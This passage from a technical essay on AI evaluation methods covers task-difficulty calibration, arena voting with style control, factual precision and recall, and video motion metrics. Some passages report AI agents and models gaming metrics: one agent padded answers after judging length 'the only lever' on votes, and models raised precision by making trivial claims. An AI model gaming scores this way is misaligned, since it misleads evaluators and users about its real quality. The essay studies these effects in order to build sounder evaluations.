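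Joint fitting then adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations at once to make the recorded results as probable as possible. To calculate that probability, the software multiplies together p for each success and 1 − p for each failure across the filled cells. The evaluator must now fix the unit as well as the zero point, because doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations changes no probability. Land and Bikel hold the average ability close to 0 and the standard deviation of abilities close to 1, so their unit is a standard deviation of panel ability and no longer a logit.

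Krsteski and Meyer warn against estimating only a single best value for each number when some systems have few results. An error in one system's ability also shifts the estimated difficulty of the tasks it tried. They instead estimate a range of plausible values for each number and pull poorly measured ones towards the centre.

The last step is to check that the difficulties do not depend on which systems are in the panel. The evaluator splits the panel at random into two halves, fits the model to each half, and correlates the two sets of difficulties. If that correlation is r, the standard Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), estimates the reliability of the full panel's difficulties. A correlation of 0.8 between the halves implies a reliability of about 0.89 for the whole panel. Random halves can share blind spots, so splitting by developer is also worthwhile. In a related check, Kordi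 and colleagues tested Qwen3 models that they had not used in their fit and found that accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the tasks to the hardest.

The attempts are the main expense. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of running one agent through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, at $350 to $500, so a panel of 30 agents would cost $10,500 to $15,000. Even then, the model cannot reliably estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent in the panel solves. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their analysis of a cybersecurity benchmark for this reason.

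### Where people and models disagree

Test makers have measured the difficulty of many exam questions on real candidates. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave four sets of such questions to 21 language models. The rank correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models was 0.39 for SAT mathematics, about 0.3 for two tests of reading and language, and 0.13 for the USMLE, the United States medical licensing exam. The medical figure is low partly because the questions were too easy for the models. In the third of medical questions that people found hardest, seven in ten were questions that more than 90% of the models got right, so the models' results barely separated those questions by difficulty.

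Still, the two kinds of difficulty are related. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. Conversely, the 23 models in *Artificial Effort* (2026) averaged 100% on adding three small numbers but struggled to count the zeros in a large grid, which behavioural economists regard as the less demanding task.

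Difficulty ratings for comparing AI systems should therefore come from a panel of AI systems. Difficulty for humans is still the right scale for claims about people, such as the claim that a system can do work most professionals cannot.

### Rating a task before anyone tries it

Asking a language model for a rating is much cheaper than running a panel. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had 12 models rate, on a percentile scale, how difficult exam questions would be for human candidates. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached rank correlations of 0.44 on 201 USMLE questions and 0.49 on 158 physician assistant exam questions.

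The models' ratings bunched together, mostly at the easy end. On the USMLE questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings averaged the 19th percentile and never went above the 68th, whereas accurate ratings would average about the 50th. When the researchers supplied a rubric that Claude Opus 5 had derived from questions of known difficulty, the ratings spread out, but all five commercial models ranked the questions less accurately.

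More capable models do not reliably rate difficulty better. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty of reading and writing questions, and that the older GPT-4.1 was the most accurate of the models tested. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 also beat GPT-5, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 against 0.34. A plausible reason is that a strong model answers most exam questions easily and so rates them as easy.

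Models also have trouble rating how difficult a task is for them. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate tasks from a graduate economics exam without solving them. They could pick out the hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings barely tracked their own success rates.

A model's internal activity provides somewhat more information about difficulty. The probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on competition problems predicted the students' difficulty scores with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. Much of that information is in the wording, since a predictor that used only the words in each problem reached 0.72 to 0.74. The probes predicted the model's own success rate less well. They reached 0.64 for two small mathematics models, but for GPT-OSS-20B they reached only 0.58 at the low reasoning setting and 0.40 at the high one. Probes also require access to a model's internals,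 which developers of the strongest systems rarely give.

A model can also be trained to predict difficulty from tasks whose difficulty has already been fitted. Ge and colleagues trained a linear predictor on coding tasks, using the problem statement, the reference solution, the tests and a language model's ratings of features such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs. It had a higher AUC than a baseline that ignored differences between tasks. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure.

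In August 2026, Krsteski and Meyer showed that AUC can make a poor predictor look good. On their data, assigning every task the same difficulty still gave an AUC of 0.715, because more capable agents succeed more often regardless of the task. Using the fitted difficulties gave 0.937.

They therefore used rank correlation on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks for AI agents. Their predictor combined the length and structure of the task description with other features, including how uncertain small language models were about each next word in a written analysis of the task. It reached a correlation of 0.40 when trained on other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.23 when the benchmark was new. Text length alone gave about 0.1 in both cases.

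If difficulties are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.40 narrows the uncertainty about a task by only 8%, and one of 0.23 narrows it by 3%. That may help a benchmark designer decide which tasks to test first, but it is too weak to set a tariff. Prediction is attractive because it uses far fewer tokens than testing. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that predictions for 100 tasks take about 4 million tokens of text, while ten agent attempts at each task take 100 million.

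### Tasks that look hard because they are faulty

If a question has a wrong answer key, strong systems will often fail it, and it will look hard. Land and Bikel searched for such questions among 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They used a four-parameter model, which adds a floor and a ceiling to the chance of success, and fitted it to each item twice, once with the ceiling at 1, so that success rises with ability, and once with the ceiling at 0, so that success falls. They ranked an item as more suspect the more its results favoured the second fit.

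Excluding questions with no single best answer, 95% of the top 200 suspects had a wrong answer key. GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong after weighing the judgments of several strong models, so the check was not fully independent of the panel. The method also needs many models. Precision in the top 100 fell from 98% with 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. A question with a correct key can produce the same pattern if weak models guess at random while strong ones share a plausible mistake, so a person should read each suspect before removing it.

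Software tasks can be faulty too. Krsteski and Meyer cite an OpenAI audit that found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined, all of which systems often failed. They suggest looking for tasks whose observed difficulty differs greatly from the predicted difficulty. One task with an incomplete description was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted, and another, which models may have seen in training, was 0.56 standard deviations easier. These two examples were selected, so they don't show how often the method works.

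### When difficulty differs from system to system

The main objection to all of these ratings is that a task has no single difficulty, because systems have different strengths. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, study this problem with a model that places systems and tasks on a common map:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty − distance

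The distance between a system and a task on the map shows how poorly the task suits that system. Suppose a system has an ability of 2 and two tasks each have a difficulty of 0. The system succeeds 82% of the time on the task at a distance of 0.5 and 50% of the time on the task at a distance of 2.

Luo and colleagues fitted the model to the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. A language model based on Phi-3 got 3,253 questions right, and one based on DeepSeek-R1 got 3,239, but on 2,158 questions (37%) only one of the two was right.

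Not all of this interaction reflects skill. On 250 logic puzzles, one model got all 122 with the answer "yes" right and all 128 with the answer "no" wrong, as it would have if it always answered "yes". When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of the correct answer's category from the scores, the Phi model fell from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

For a group of 100 models, the map also improved predictions of results the researchers had held back from the fit, raising the typical probability assigned to the actual result from 70% to 72%. The gain is small, but the comparison model already let each system's strength vary by type of task and by correct answer. Much of the interaction may therefore come from differences between broad kinds of task, which an evaluator can handle by calibrating each kind separately.

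All systems should share the same tariff, because a tariff that fell wherever a system was strong would cancel out its strengths. A diver who finds twists easy still earns full credit for them. However, a common tariff has a weakness when systems choose their own tasks. In the example above, both tasks carry the same credit, but choosing the one that suits the system gives it a 1.5-logit advantage.

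### When the system invents the task

A research question that an AI system made up for itself has no past results. The evaluator can match it to calibrated tasks of a similar kind or give it to the reference panel.

Either way, someone must first write down the task the system actually attempted, including its interpretation and scope, and set a standard for success. In open-ended work, a judge has to apply that standard. Liu and colleagues, for example, used Gemini 3 Pro to grade professional tasks from 44 occupations. Any errors in the judge's grades carry over into the estimated difficulties.

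Raters match the task by comparing it with calibrated neighbours and saying which is harder, without seeing the system's answer. If they place it above tasks of difficulty 0.5 and below tasks of difficulty 2, its difficulty is probably between those values. Single comparisons by language models are unreliable. The best of the seven models that Xiong and colleagues tested this way was right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and swapping the order of the two questions changed 15% to 17% of its verdicts. An evaluator should therefore collect many comparisons, with each pair shown in both orders.

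The panel gives a more reliable estimate than matching because its members' abilities are already known from calibrated tasks. Suppose matching gives a difficulty of 1.5 with a standard error of 1, and 30 panel attempts give 1.0 with a standard error of 0.4. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared error gives 1.07, close to the panel's figure. If all 30 attempts fail, the evaluator gets only a lower limit on the difficulty. The panel's success rate is probably below 10%, which puts the task at least 2.2 logits above the panel's ability. The system under evaluation should not be part of the panel, since its success would lower the rating of the task it chose.

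The panel also has an advantage because it is given the question, which the system had to find. If finding the question was the hard part, the panel's success rate will understate the difficulty. Giving some panel members only the original request would show how often other systems arrive at the same question.

The panel may cost too much for long research tasks. Kirgis and colleagues allowed their research agents $3,000 per run, and at that rate 30 attempts at a single question would cost $90,000. Most evaluators would have to rely on matching and report a range of difficulties.

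## Judge execution without rewarding style

After the difficulty of the attempted task is rated, someone still has to judge how well the system carried it out. When there is no answer key, people or language models judge the answers by reading them, and they can mistake a good layout for good work. The best-known correction for this comes from websites where visitors vote between two AI answers to the same question. The visitor sets the question, so neither system can choose an easier one, but each still chooses how to interpret it, how much to say and what style to use.

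### From votes to ratings

On Arena, which used to be called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads the answers of two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns many such votes into ratings:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rating A − rating B)))

Here p is the chance that a voter prefers A's answer. This is the Rasch formula with the opponent's rating in place of the task's difficulty. As in the Rasch model, the results determine only the differences between ratings, so the statistician chooses the overall level, often by setting the average rating to 1,000.

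Leaderboards usually multiply the logits by 400 / ln(10), or about 173.7, so that a gap of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning. With a gap of 100 points, the higher-rated system should win 64% of votes. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A's predicted win rate against C is 76%, even if the two have never been compared directly.

A rating based on votes measures whatever makes people vote for an answer. If voters like long answers with bold headings, a system that writes them will get a higher rating, whether or not it is right more often.

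### Adding style to the regression

In August 2024 the research group that ran the site described a correction in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). *Style control* adds measured features of presentation to the rating model so that they are not counted as quality. The original version has four: the answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and its numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. The regression becomes

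ln(p / (1 − p)) = rating A − rating B + c₁ × length + c₂ × headings + c₃ × lists + c₄ × bold

where each feature stands for the difference between A's answer and B's. The software estimates the four coefficients together with the ratings.

The size of a coefficient means little without the unit of its feature. LMSYS first takes the relative difference between the two answers, (A − B) / (A + B). A gap of 20 tokens is therefore 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. LMSYS then standardises the relative difference, so one unit is one standard deviation across all the votes. If that standard deviation were 0.3, answers of 650 and 350 tokens would differ by one unit.

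The published coefficient for length was 0.249. On the usual scale it is worth

0.249 × 400 / ln(10) = 43 points

for one unit of length. Suppose voters prefer A to B 60% of the time, which is a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are usually one unit longer. If the two systems format their answers alike, style control attributes 43 of those points to length and leaves A with a lead of 27. The adjusted model therefore predicts that A would win 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

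Because each system has its own rating, the regression estimates the effect of length mainly from votes where a system departed from its usual length, such as when a usually brief system wrote a long answer. It then applies that estimate to the lasting differences in length between systems. This assumes that an extra paragraph is worth the same to voters regardless of which system wrote it or why.

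### Current estimates

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat assistant from the same base model, then asked people to vote between the assistants' answers. In a second stage, the agents saw the votes on their own assistants and trained them further, and new voters compared the answers. Both stages used the same kind of standardised feature as Arena, so the coefficients are roughly comparable.

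| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, stage 1 (95% interval) | RSI Arena, stage 2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

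The length coefficient was equivalent to 29 points in the first stage and 68 in the second. The two fits used only 795 and 1,096 votes, and the increase is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be noise. The coefficient for list items was much larger in both stages than on Arena. An evaluator who used Arena's 2024 coefficients would have corrected these votes mostly for length and hardly at all for lists.

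A much larger French study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), separates the features somewhat better. It analysed votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. Its main model covers 127,092 votes on 116 systems and includes length, formatting and several measures of language. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning (95% interval 8.8% to 13.6%), or about 18 points. For length, the increase was 8.3% (5.7% to 10.6%), or about 14 points. Variety of vocabulary, which Arena does not measure, had the largest positive association, at 16.8% (14.9% to 18.9%), or 27 points.

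These figures aren't comparable with the 0.249, because the French study standardises the plain difference between two answers, so a gap of 200 tokens counts the same whether the answers have 100 and 300 tokens or 1,100 and 1,300. The features also overlap. On the same votes, the estimate for bold was 20.4% when the model included only formatting and 11.0% when it also included length and language.

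Small coefficients can still move a system many places in the ranking, because many systems have similar ratings. The table shows some of the larger changes in rank on Chatbot Arena in August 2024, after controlling for length and formatting, and on Compar:IA, after controlling for formatting alone.

| System | Leaderboard | Rank without control | Rank with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | Chatbot Arena | 6 | 18 |
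| GPT-4o mini | Chatbot Arena | 6 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Chatbot Arena | 16 | 10 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | Compar:IA | 3 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Compar:IA | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 | Compar:IA | 45 | 27 |

Adding controls for length and language moved 36 of the 116 systems on Compar:IA by at least ten places. The site's public leaderboard also applies style control by default, and on 27 July 2026 GPT-5.3 ranked 47th or first depending on that setting. In the first stage of RSI Arena, NVIDIA's chat version of the base model led the best agent-trained assistant by 1,182 points to 1,161. With style control, their scores were nearly equal, at 1,094 and 1,095 respectively.

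Huang and colleagues note that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search ranking went back to plain Bradley–Terry by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently when the answers came from web searches. In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases in one kind of vote, one toward the answer on the left and the other toward models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

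### When the correction removes quality

Bold headings may win votes because they help people find what they need. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies of teaching materials, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped learners remember and apply the material. If the same holds for answers from an AI system, correcting for formatting takes away credit that the system earned by being clear.

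A system's style can also result from its ability. A system that identifies four relevant cases when its rival identifies two will write a longer answer, probably with a list. Style control subtracts the same 43 points per unit of extra length whether the extra words are padding or describe the two cases the rival missed. On Compar:IA, average use of bold, lists and headings correlates with the unadjusted rating at 0.60. This could be because better systems write clearer answers or because formatting itself wins votes.

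Comparing the adjusted ranking with an independent measure of capability might help decide between these explanations. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for the 38 systems that appear in both. The rank correlation was 0.72 without any controls, 0.70 after controlling for formatting, and 0.64 with the full set of controls. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they tried, though every interval for the change included zero. The benchmarks mostly reward correct answers to closed questions, and voters care about other things too. Still, if style control uncovers the more capable system, we would expect the correlation to rise, and it didn't.

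The correction can also adjust for things other than presentation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar arena that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. The control lowers the scores of slow systems, including those that are slow because they reason for longer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned unformatted text through the connection Scale AI used, and they tended to rank lower there. Correcting for that is easier to defend, because the missing formatting came from the connection and was unrelated to the models' reasoning.

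For these reasons, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. The difference between them shows how much a system's position depends on the aspects of presentation that were measured, but not which position is right.

### What the correction leaves in

A regression can remove the effect of a stylistic feature only if someone has measured that feature. Counts of headings and lists don't capture confident wording, flattery or vagueness, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people noticed fewer errors in confident answers. A count of headings also wouldn't have captured the teenage persona of the chatbot Eugene Goostman, but the effect of that persona belongs in the difficulty rating.

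A feature's effect also varies with the setting, so one coefficient per feature cannot capture it. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning after a single question, but only 3.1% higher odds in longer conversations. Users choose whether to continue a conversation, so this difference may reflect the kind of conversation rather than how voters read. One standard deviation more length was associated with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones. A single length correction therefore probably subtracts too little from a system that expands very short answers and too much from one that lengthens answers that are already long.

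Developers have a reason to find such gaps, and in RSI Arena the developers were AI agents with access to the votes. One of them concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and tried to make its assistant write more. The median answer from the assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508. Even with style control, that assistant gained 172 points relative to NVIDIA's version, while its progress on benchmarks rose by 4 percentage points. Some of that gain is surely real, because 61 tokens are too few to answer many questions properly. Some may come from an effect of length that style control didn't remove. The assistant trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with no change in length, so writing more was not the only way to improve.

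A system could also adapt to the correction. If it drops its headings and bold text, its measured style falls, and its adjusted rating rises unless voters dislike the change. It can then use confident phrasing for emphasis, which the correction does not penalize. Developers who can try many versions are most likely to find such a style. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing on Arena and unequal access to its data, and argues that the unequal access lets providers overfit to the leaderboard.

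### One format for every answer

An evaluator can make style the same for every system instead of estimating its effect on scores. The simplest way is to require one format in the instructions, such as plain prose of 300 to 400 words. This avoids altering the answers afterwards, but the evaluation then also tests whether a system follows formatting rules. In RSI Arena, a set of graduate science questions required a last line beginning with "Answer:". The assistant trained by Step 5 Preview left that line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, far below the score expected from guessing. An evaluator who requires a format should accept any answer a reader can identify, and should report compliance separately. A word limit also restricts how much a system can attempt, so it suits small tasks better than research.

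The alternative is to let systems write as they like, have another model rewrite all the answers in one style, and judge them again. This helps more with AI judges than with human ones. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five language models pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted and the other in plain prose. An unbiased judge should call a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted version 76 percentage points more often than the plain one, and the gap was 68 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 10 for GPT-4o. Two people judged 30 of the pairs and preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, but the sample is too small to distinguish that from an even split. Putting every answer into plain prose therefore removes a large bias for most of these AI judges.

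Length is harder to standardise because shortening a long answer may remove substance. Soumik also tested answers padded to about 2.8 times their length. Llama 3.3-70B preferred the padded version by 44 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter one by 12, so a length correction fitted to one AI judge could make another worse. When the shorter answer had been truncated, all five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

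Rewriting also reduces language models' tendency to favour their own answers. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two models' answers in a common style. Measured self-preference fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The remaining preference may come from the content, such as the arguments a model tends to choose.

Rewriting can also reveal judging errors that have nothing to do with style. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student math solutions that an AI judge had mis-scored by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format with the same logic. The judge was still off by at least two points on 88.9% of them, because it had trouble following the students' reasoning.

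A capable model may repair an answer while rewriting it, by supplying a missing step or making a vague claim precise. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) limits this risk for questions with short answers. It prompts a model for two versions in the same style that differ only in the essence of the answer, then checks that the shared text does not reveal the decision. The essence of a proof or a research paper can't be separated from the rest of the text in this way, so an evaluator can instead plant known errors in some answers before rewriting and count how many survive. If 5 of 50 disappear, the rewritten versions look better than the originals deserve, and systems that make many errors benefit most.

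Judging both the original and rewritten answers helps show how much of a system's lead depends on presentation. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes on the original answers and 52% on the rewritten ones, with 400 votes on each. A's lead falls from 70 rating points to 14, so about 56 points depended on presentation. The drop of 8 percentage points is 2.3 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of an effect. Unlike a regression on ordinary votes, this comparison changes the presentation while holding the content fixed, provided the rewriting was faithful. It doesn't show whether those 56 points came from decoration or useful clarity, and how much clarity should count depends on the task. It belongs in the score for a patient leaflet, where judges should mark it under its own heading, but should hardly affect the score for a proof.

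LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials of this kind in 2024, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one in 2026. The evidence on human voters is therefore mostly observational.

### A procedure for judges

Gymnastics keeps execution judges away from the difficulty score. AI evaluation can go further because a written answer can be edited before anyone scores it.

1. A first group supplies the same written task and standard of success that the difficulty rating requires. The standard lists what a complete answer must contain, since a judge who only subtracts for errors will favour answers that say very little.
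2. An editor removes the system's name, any difficulty rating and any remark about difficulty, such as "this notoriously hard problem", then puts the answers into one format.
3. Judges who took no part in the first step mark each answer against its own standard, independently, and point to the passage behind every deduction. A mark of 8 should mean the same quality of work on an easy task as on a hard one.
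4. Where judges compare two answers to the same task, they see each pair in both orders. Soumik counts a pair as a tie if an AI judge changes its verdict when the order changes.
5. Other judges mark the original versions of a sample, which shows how much presentation mattered.

An expert can see that a theorem is deep even when its difficulty rating is hidden, so the evaluator should test whether difficulty affects the marks. One way is to run the two-group experiment suggested earlier for difficulty bias, telling one group of markers that the tasks are hard and the other that they are easy. If both groups mark the same 200 answers out of 10, and the differences between their marks have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.11. An average difference of 0.3 would then be clear evidence that perceived difficulty affects the marks.

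That test shows whether a label influences judges. The evaluator can also test the influence of the work itself by planting the same fault, such as an unjustified step that the conclusion depends on, in answers to easy and hard tasks. If judges deduct two points on the easy tasks and one on the hard ones, they are giving credit for difficulty, which the difficulty score also counts. A correlation alone between the two scores is much weaker evidence of this double counting, as the gymnastics studies showed.

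Leakage can also run the other way, when a fluent solution makes the problem look easy to the people rating its difficulty. The evaluator can measure this by showing some raters a good answer and others a bad one, and comparing their difficulty ratings.

Soumik measured how position, length, formatting and a shared model family sway AI judges, but did not test the effect of a difficulty label. Until somebody runs that experiment at scale, the main reasons to hide the ratings are the suspected difficulty bias in women's gymnastics and how little effort hiding them takes.

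## Score outputs that avoid errors by attempting little

A system can make its task easier even within a single answer. If an evaluator scores answers mainly by counting errors, a system can do well by making few claims, or only claims that are almost certain to be right. Gymnastics guards against this by deducting points for short routines. AI evaluators need something similar for long answers, video clips and questions that a system may decline.

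### Ten safe claims or forty useful ones

Evaluators usually check a long factual answer by splitting it into short claims and looking for evidence for each. *Factual precision* is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

Suppose two systems write a biography of the same scientist. The first makes 10 obviously true claims, such as that she was a person and worked in science, so its precision is 100%. The second makes 40 substantial claims about her discoveries and career, of which 36 are true, so its precision is 90%. The first system scores 10 points higher, though a reader learns almost nothing from its biography.

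Training a model to raise precision can produce this kind of answer. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Qwen2.5-14B for truthfulness alone. Its precision on the LongWiki test rose from 0.435 to 0.724. Its *recall*, the share of a good answer's expected content that the model's answer includes, fell from 0.661 to 0.369. On two other tests recall hardly changed, but judges preferred the new model's answers to the original's only 37% and 15% of the time.

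*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from retraining one small model with five published methods for improving accuracy. The method with the highest precision on biographies produced one-sentence answers that averaged 0.4 supported claims each. On a second set of prompts, most of its answers contained no checkable claim. Its precision on that set was 0.101 if those answers counted as zero and 0.781 if the evaluator left them out.

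### F1@K and the choice of K

A common remedy, F1@K, combines precision with a simple measure of recall. The evaluator sets a target of K supported claims, and an answer with S supported claims has

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This formula is the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. The two biographies score as follows for different values of K.

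| K | 10 obvious claims, all true | 40 substantial claims, 36 true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

The short biography scores higher if K is 11 or less, and the long one does if K is 12 or more. *VERISCORE* (2024), a widely used scoring method, sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested. An answer's score therefore depends on which other models are in the test. If every developer trained its models to write less, K would fall too. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool of models could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. They fixed K at 20 for biographies.

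Even with a fixed K, the formula ignores how valuable each claim is. A biography with 40 obvious claims would score a perfect 1.00 at any K up to 40. True but irrelevant claims also count, and Amatya and colleagues found some in 36% to 46% of the biographies from each method that wrote at length. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points, but this drop is probably an overestimate, because two human checkers agreed with only 55% of the removals they reviewed.

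Rewarding quantity too strongly can make responses worse overall. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that a model trained for precision and relevance won 54.4% of comparisons with the original model. A version with a large extra reward for detail made 88% more factual claims at similar precision, but won only 45.7%.

### Removing trivial and repeated claims

The Core method filters out obvious and repeated claims before anyone checks the rest. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an addition to existing measures of precision. It works in four steps.

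1. A language model splits the answer into claims, as usual.
2. A second model estimates how likely each claim is, given statements that hold for any subject of that kind, such as "this is a person" or "this person is famous". The claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability. A claim with a 90% probability has a weight of about 0.1, and one with a 1% probability has a weight of 4.6. Claims that follow directly from the general statements drop out.
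3. A program selects the claims with the greatest total weight, under the condition that no selected claim implies another. "She was a physicist" and "she was a physicist at Leiden" cannot both stay, and the second normally has the higher weight. Most of the selected claims must also follow from the sentences they came from, in case the splitting went wrong.
4. The evaluator checks only the selected claims and calculates precision from them.

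Jiang and colleagues tested the method by training models to write trivial or repetitive text. The table shows the precision of the biographies these models wrote.

| Biographies | Without Core | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without the Core filter, GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 28 points higher than Mistral's normal biographies, but with the filter it scored almost nothing. The filter may also remove useful claims, since it lowered the precision of Mistral's normal medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%.

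Core would remove the ten obvious claims in the example above. But it still measures only precision, so a biography with a single substantial, true claim would score 100%.

### Measuring what an answer leaves out

A better measure of recall starts from a list of facts that the answer should contain. The list is easy to make when the evaluator supplies the facts. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) gave models a set of claims to write up. When the model had to include every claim, the paper used F1, with recall measured against the full set. When the model could choose which claims to include, as in a summary, the paper used precision alone, so a summary could still score well by saying too little.

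For open questions, someone has to compile the list, and *Beyond Precision* by Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (April 2026) automates this. The method retrieves documents about the question, extracts short facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The fact's importance is a weighted sum of the two ratings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *Importance-aware recall* is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all facts on the list.

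Suppose the list has four facts with importance weights of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25. An answer that covers the first two has a recall of 3.5 / 4.25 = 82%, and one that covers the last two has a recall of 18%. Without the weights, both would get 50%.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models and found that they covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list. The results also show that a longer answer need not be more complete. On LongFact, a set of questions on many topics, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 8.1 claims for every fact on the list, while GPT-4o mini made 5.2. Gemini's unweighted recall was only slightly higher (44.4% against 42.6%), and its precision was much lower (28.6% against 38.6%).

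The paper's main conclusion is that models do much better on precision than on recall, but on LongFact three of the six had higher recall than precision. The precision figures also look too low. On biographies they range from 6% to 14%, while Jiang and colleagues measured 54% for a similar Mistral model on a different set of people. True claims probably failed the check because the retrieved documents did not mention them. Amatya and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when they checked claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, which lowered precision by about 20 points. Retrieving too few documents also makes the list of expected facts incomplete, so the accuracy of the recall figures depends on the search as well.

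### Video clips that hardly move

Generated video had the same problem in 2024, when near-still clips scored well on several measures of quality. One of these, subject consistency, measures how well the main subject keeps its appearance from frame to frame, so a clip in which almost nothing moves is unlikely to score badly.

*Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2024) compared such measures with a motion score, which combined several measures of change within a clip and closely matched human ratings of motion. Across the six systems examined, the correlation between subject consistency and motion ranged from −0.87 to −0.91. It was −0.88 for GEN-2 and Pika, two commercial systems of the time. Some of this correlation is built in, because the motion score partly measures how much successive frames differ. For the same reason, a still picture could easily score well on subject consistency.

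To correct this, the study divided the range of motion scores into 12 equal bands, averaged the quality of a system's clips within each band, and then averaged the 12 results. This changed the ranking considerably. The table shows the combined quality scores for GEN-2 and FreeNoise-Lavie, a research system.

| System | Low motion | Medium motion | High motion | All 12 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
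| GEN-2 | 93.4 | 45.4 | 0.0 | 43.6 |
| FreeNoise-Lavie | 65.9 | 87.7 | 45.5 | 66.3 |

GEN-2's zero for high motion may reflect a lack of fast clips rather than terrible ones, because the published figures fit a rule that scores a band without clips as zero. On smoothness of motion, for example, GEN-2 scored 49.7 overall and FreeNoise-Lavie scored 71.7. We would expect these scores if GEN-2 had clips in six bands, with an average of 99.4, and FreeNoise-Lavie had clips in nine, with an average of 95.6. FreeNoise-Lavie's lead therefore came from its wider range of motion, not from smoother clips.

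A wide range of motion is useful only if the motion suits the request, so a system shouldn't gain credit for covering another band of motion by making a portrait jump about. The study checked the fit between prompt and motion separately, by testing whether livelier prompts produced livelier clips. GEN-2 scored 82.5% on that test and FreeNoise-Lavie 58.7%.

### Answers that copy their source

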